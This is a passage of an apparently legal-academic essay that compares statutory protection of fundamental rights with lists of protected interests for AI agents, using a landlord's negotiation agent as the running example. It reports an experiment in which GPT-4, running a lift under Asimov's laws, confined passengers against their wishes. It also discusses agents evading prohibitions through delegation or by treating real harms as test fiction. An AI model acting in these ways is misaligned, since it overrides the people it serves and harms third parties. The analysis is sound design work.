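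The agent may have to look at the letter to find out whose it is. As with the prisoners' legal letters in *Leech*, it should read only as much as it needs to find that out. It could stop at the name and letterhead, tell the landlord that the tenant's letter has arrived by mistake, and offer to forward it.

An agent that has already processed the whole letter could still use what it learned to choose its next offer, even if it promises not to quote the letter, much as investigators can use a compelled answer to find other evidence. The safest remedy is to have a new session with no access to the letter take over the negotiation.

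The list would need careful wording to cover these two cases. Nobody has forced this tenant to disclose anything, so an entry that copied Lord Phillips's narrow account of legal professional privilege in *McE* might not cover the letter. An entry for other people's confidential communications with their lawyers would cover it.

An entry for "liberty" might not protect the tenant from being locked out, because a tenant on the doorstep is still free to go elsewhere, like the man stopped on the bridge in *Bird v Jones*. An agent that took "property" to mean ownership could conclude that the entry supported the landlord, who owns the flat. It would be clearer to list a person's access to their home.

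The tenant should also have a chance to respond before the agent does anything so serious. Like the owner of the demolished house in *Cooper*, the tenant might have a good answer, such as having paid the rent that morning.

The agent also should not be able to avoid the restriction by asking the lock company's software to disable the key. Mowshowitz notes that the new Model Spec requires OpenAI's models not to get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. They must also treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent following that rule could not justify disabling the key on the grounds that the tenant was probably fictional.

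### Three ways to write the list

A designer could give the agent a closed list of protected interests, an open standard such as "avoid serious harm to others", or a list with a residual clause covering similar interests. The difference would matter if, for example, the agent could also email the tenant's employer about the unpaid rent and the designer had not thought of the tenant's reputation.

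| Design | Lawyer's letter | Door key | Email to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Protected if the entry covers confidential legal advice | Protected if the entry covers access to a home | Allowed |
| Open standard | Depends on the agent's judgment | Probably protected | Depends on the agent's judgment |
| List with a residual clause | Protected by its own entry | Protected by its own entry | Agent should stop and ask |

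A closed list is the easiest to test, because a developer can run the agent through hundreds of cases about the items on it, such as letters and locks. But the people who write the list can forget some interests. Judges could still protect personal liberty and native title when lists of fundamental rights left them out, but an agent with a closed list would have no reason to look beyond it.

A closed list can also protect too much. If one entry is "access to the courts", an agent that applies it literally could rarely settle a dispute, because settling usually means someone gives up a claim. The entry should prohibit blocking a person's claim without their agreement.

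An open standard can cover interests the designer forgot, but it leaves the agent more room for error. He and colleagues told GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to let humans come to harm. A passenger had told it that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe, though it later let them out. A specific rule against confining people would have given it a strong reason to open the doors.

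A list with a residual clause is probably the best of the three, although no experiment has compared them in this setting. It firmly protects the interests people can foresee and gives some protection to the rest. The Australian Law Reform Commission's terms of reference had such a clause but did not define the word "similar" in it.

An AI designer could use a more precise test. A sensible one would be whether the agent is about to take away something the person already has, and whether the loss would be serious or hard to reverse. The first part comes from a distinction that explains many of the disputed cases, such as the one between losing citizenship and applying for it. The second comes from Lord Hope's concern in *Ahmed* with how severe the interference was. The email to the employer meets both parts, because the tenant has a good reputation at work and the agent cannot undo the email's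 effect once the employer has read it.

The two parts of the list could also have different consequences. A general instruction would not be enough for the agent to interfere with a listed interest. If an interest were covered only by the residual clause, the agent would pause and ask the landlord, who might know that the employer had guaranteed the rent and expected to hear about arrears. Heightened scrutiny plays a similar role in English law.

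Each request for approval makes the agent less useful, since people use agents to avoid making every decision themselves. If the agent asked the landlord about every minor inconvenience to the tenant, the landlord would soon start approving its requests without reading them. The residual clause therefore has to be fairly narrow.

### Where the comparison with statutes fails

The biggest difference is that a landlord, unlike Parliament, cannot remove someone else's rights just by using clear words. The instruction "disable the key and read the letter" is clear, but the landlord has no authority over either matter. Only the tenant can waive the confidentiality of the lawyer's advice, and in many places a landlord needs a court order before excluding a tenant.

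A user is like a minister making rules under an Act, who cannot extend that power by wording the rules more strongly. If an instruction would harm someone else, an agent should therefore check whether the user clearly asked for that harm and whether the user is entitled to authorise it.

Clear words still matter when the answer to the second question is yes. The landlord may be entitled to sue the tenant for the rent, but a lawsuit could hurt the tenant much more than an email would. An agent told only to settle the dispute should not start a court case unless the landlord expressly asks it to.

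Requiring the landlord to be explicit also achieves less than requiring it of Parliament, because the landlord gives instructions in private and faces none of the political consequences that Lord Hoffmann had in mind in *Simms*. Having to spell out the request may make the landlord reconsider, and it creates a record of who made the decision, but it gives the tenant no say.

The company that writes the list also lacks Parliament's authority. Kolt and colleagues object that AI companies often choose their models' principles with little public input or scrutiny. OpenAI has a related worry that if models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions very broadly. A short list of widely accepted interests leaves less to the company's opinions than an open standard does, but the company still chooses the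 entries. Parliament can at least pass an Act if it dislikes a right that judges have recognised.

Finally, no court checks the agent's interpretation before it acts. Courts often intervene late in ordinary cases too, and the tribunal fees in *UNISON* lasted four years before the Supreme Court quashed them. But that judgment was public, so every later minister could see what the law required. If an agent reads the tenant's letter and makes a well-judged offer, the tenant may never find out that it read the letter. The same model may be working for thousands of other landlords, so it could repeat a mistake many times before anyone complains.

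Kolt points out that developers can design AI agents to keep detailed records of what they do, which human agents rarely do. These records could help the tenant prove that the agent had opened the letter or disabled the key, but they would not get the tenant back into the flat that night. The agent therefore needs to resolve serious doubts before it acts.
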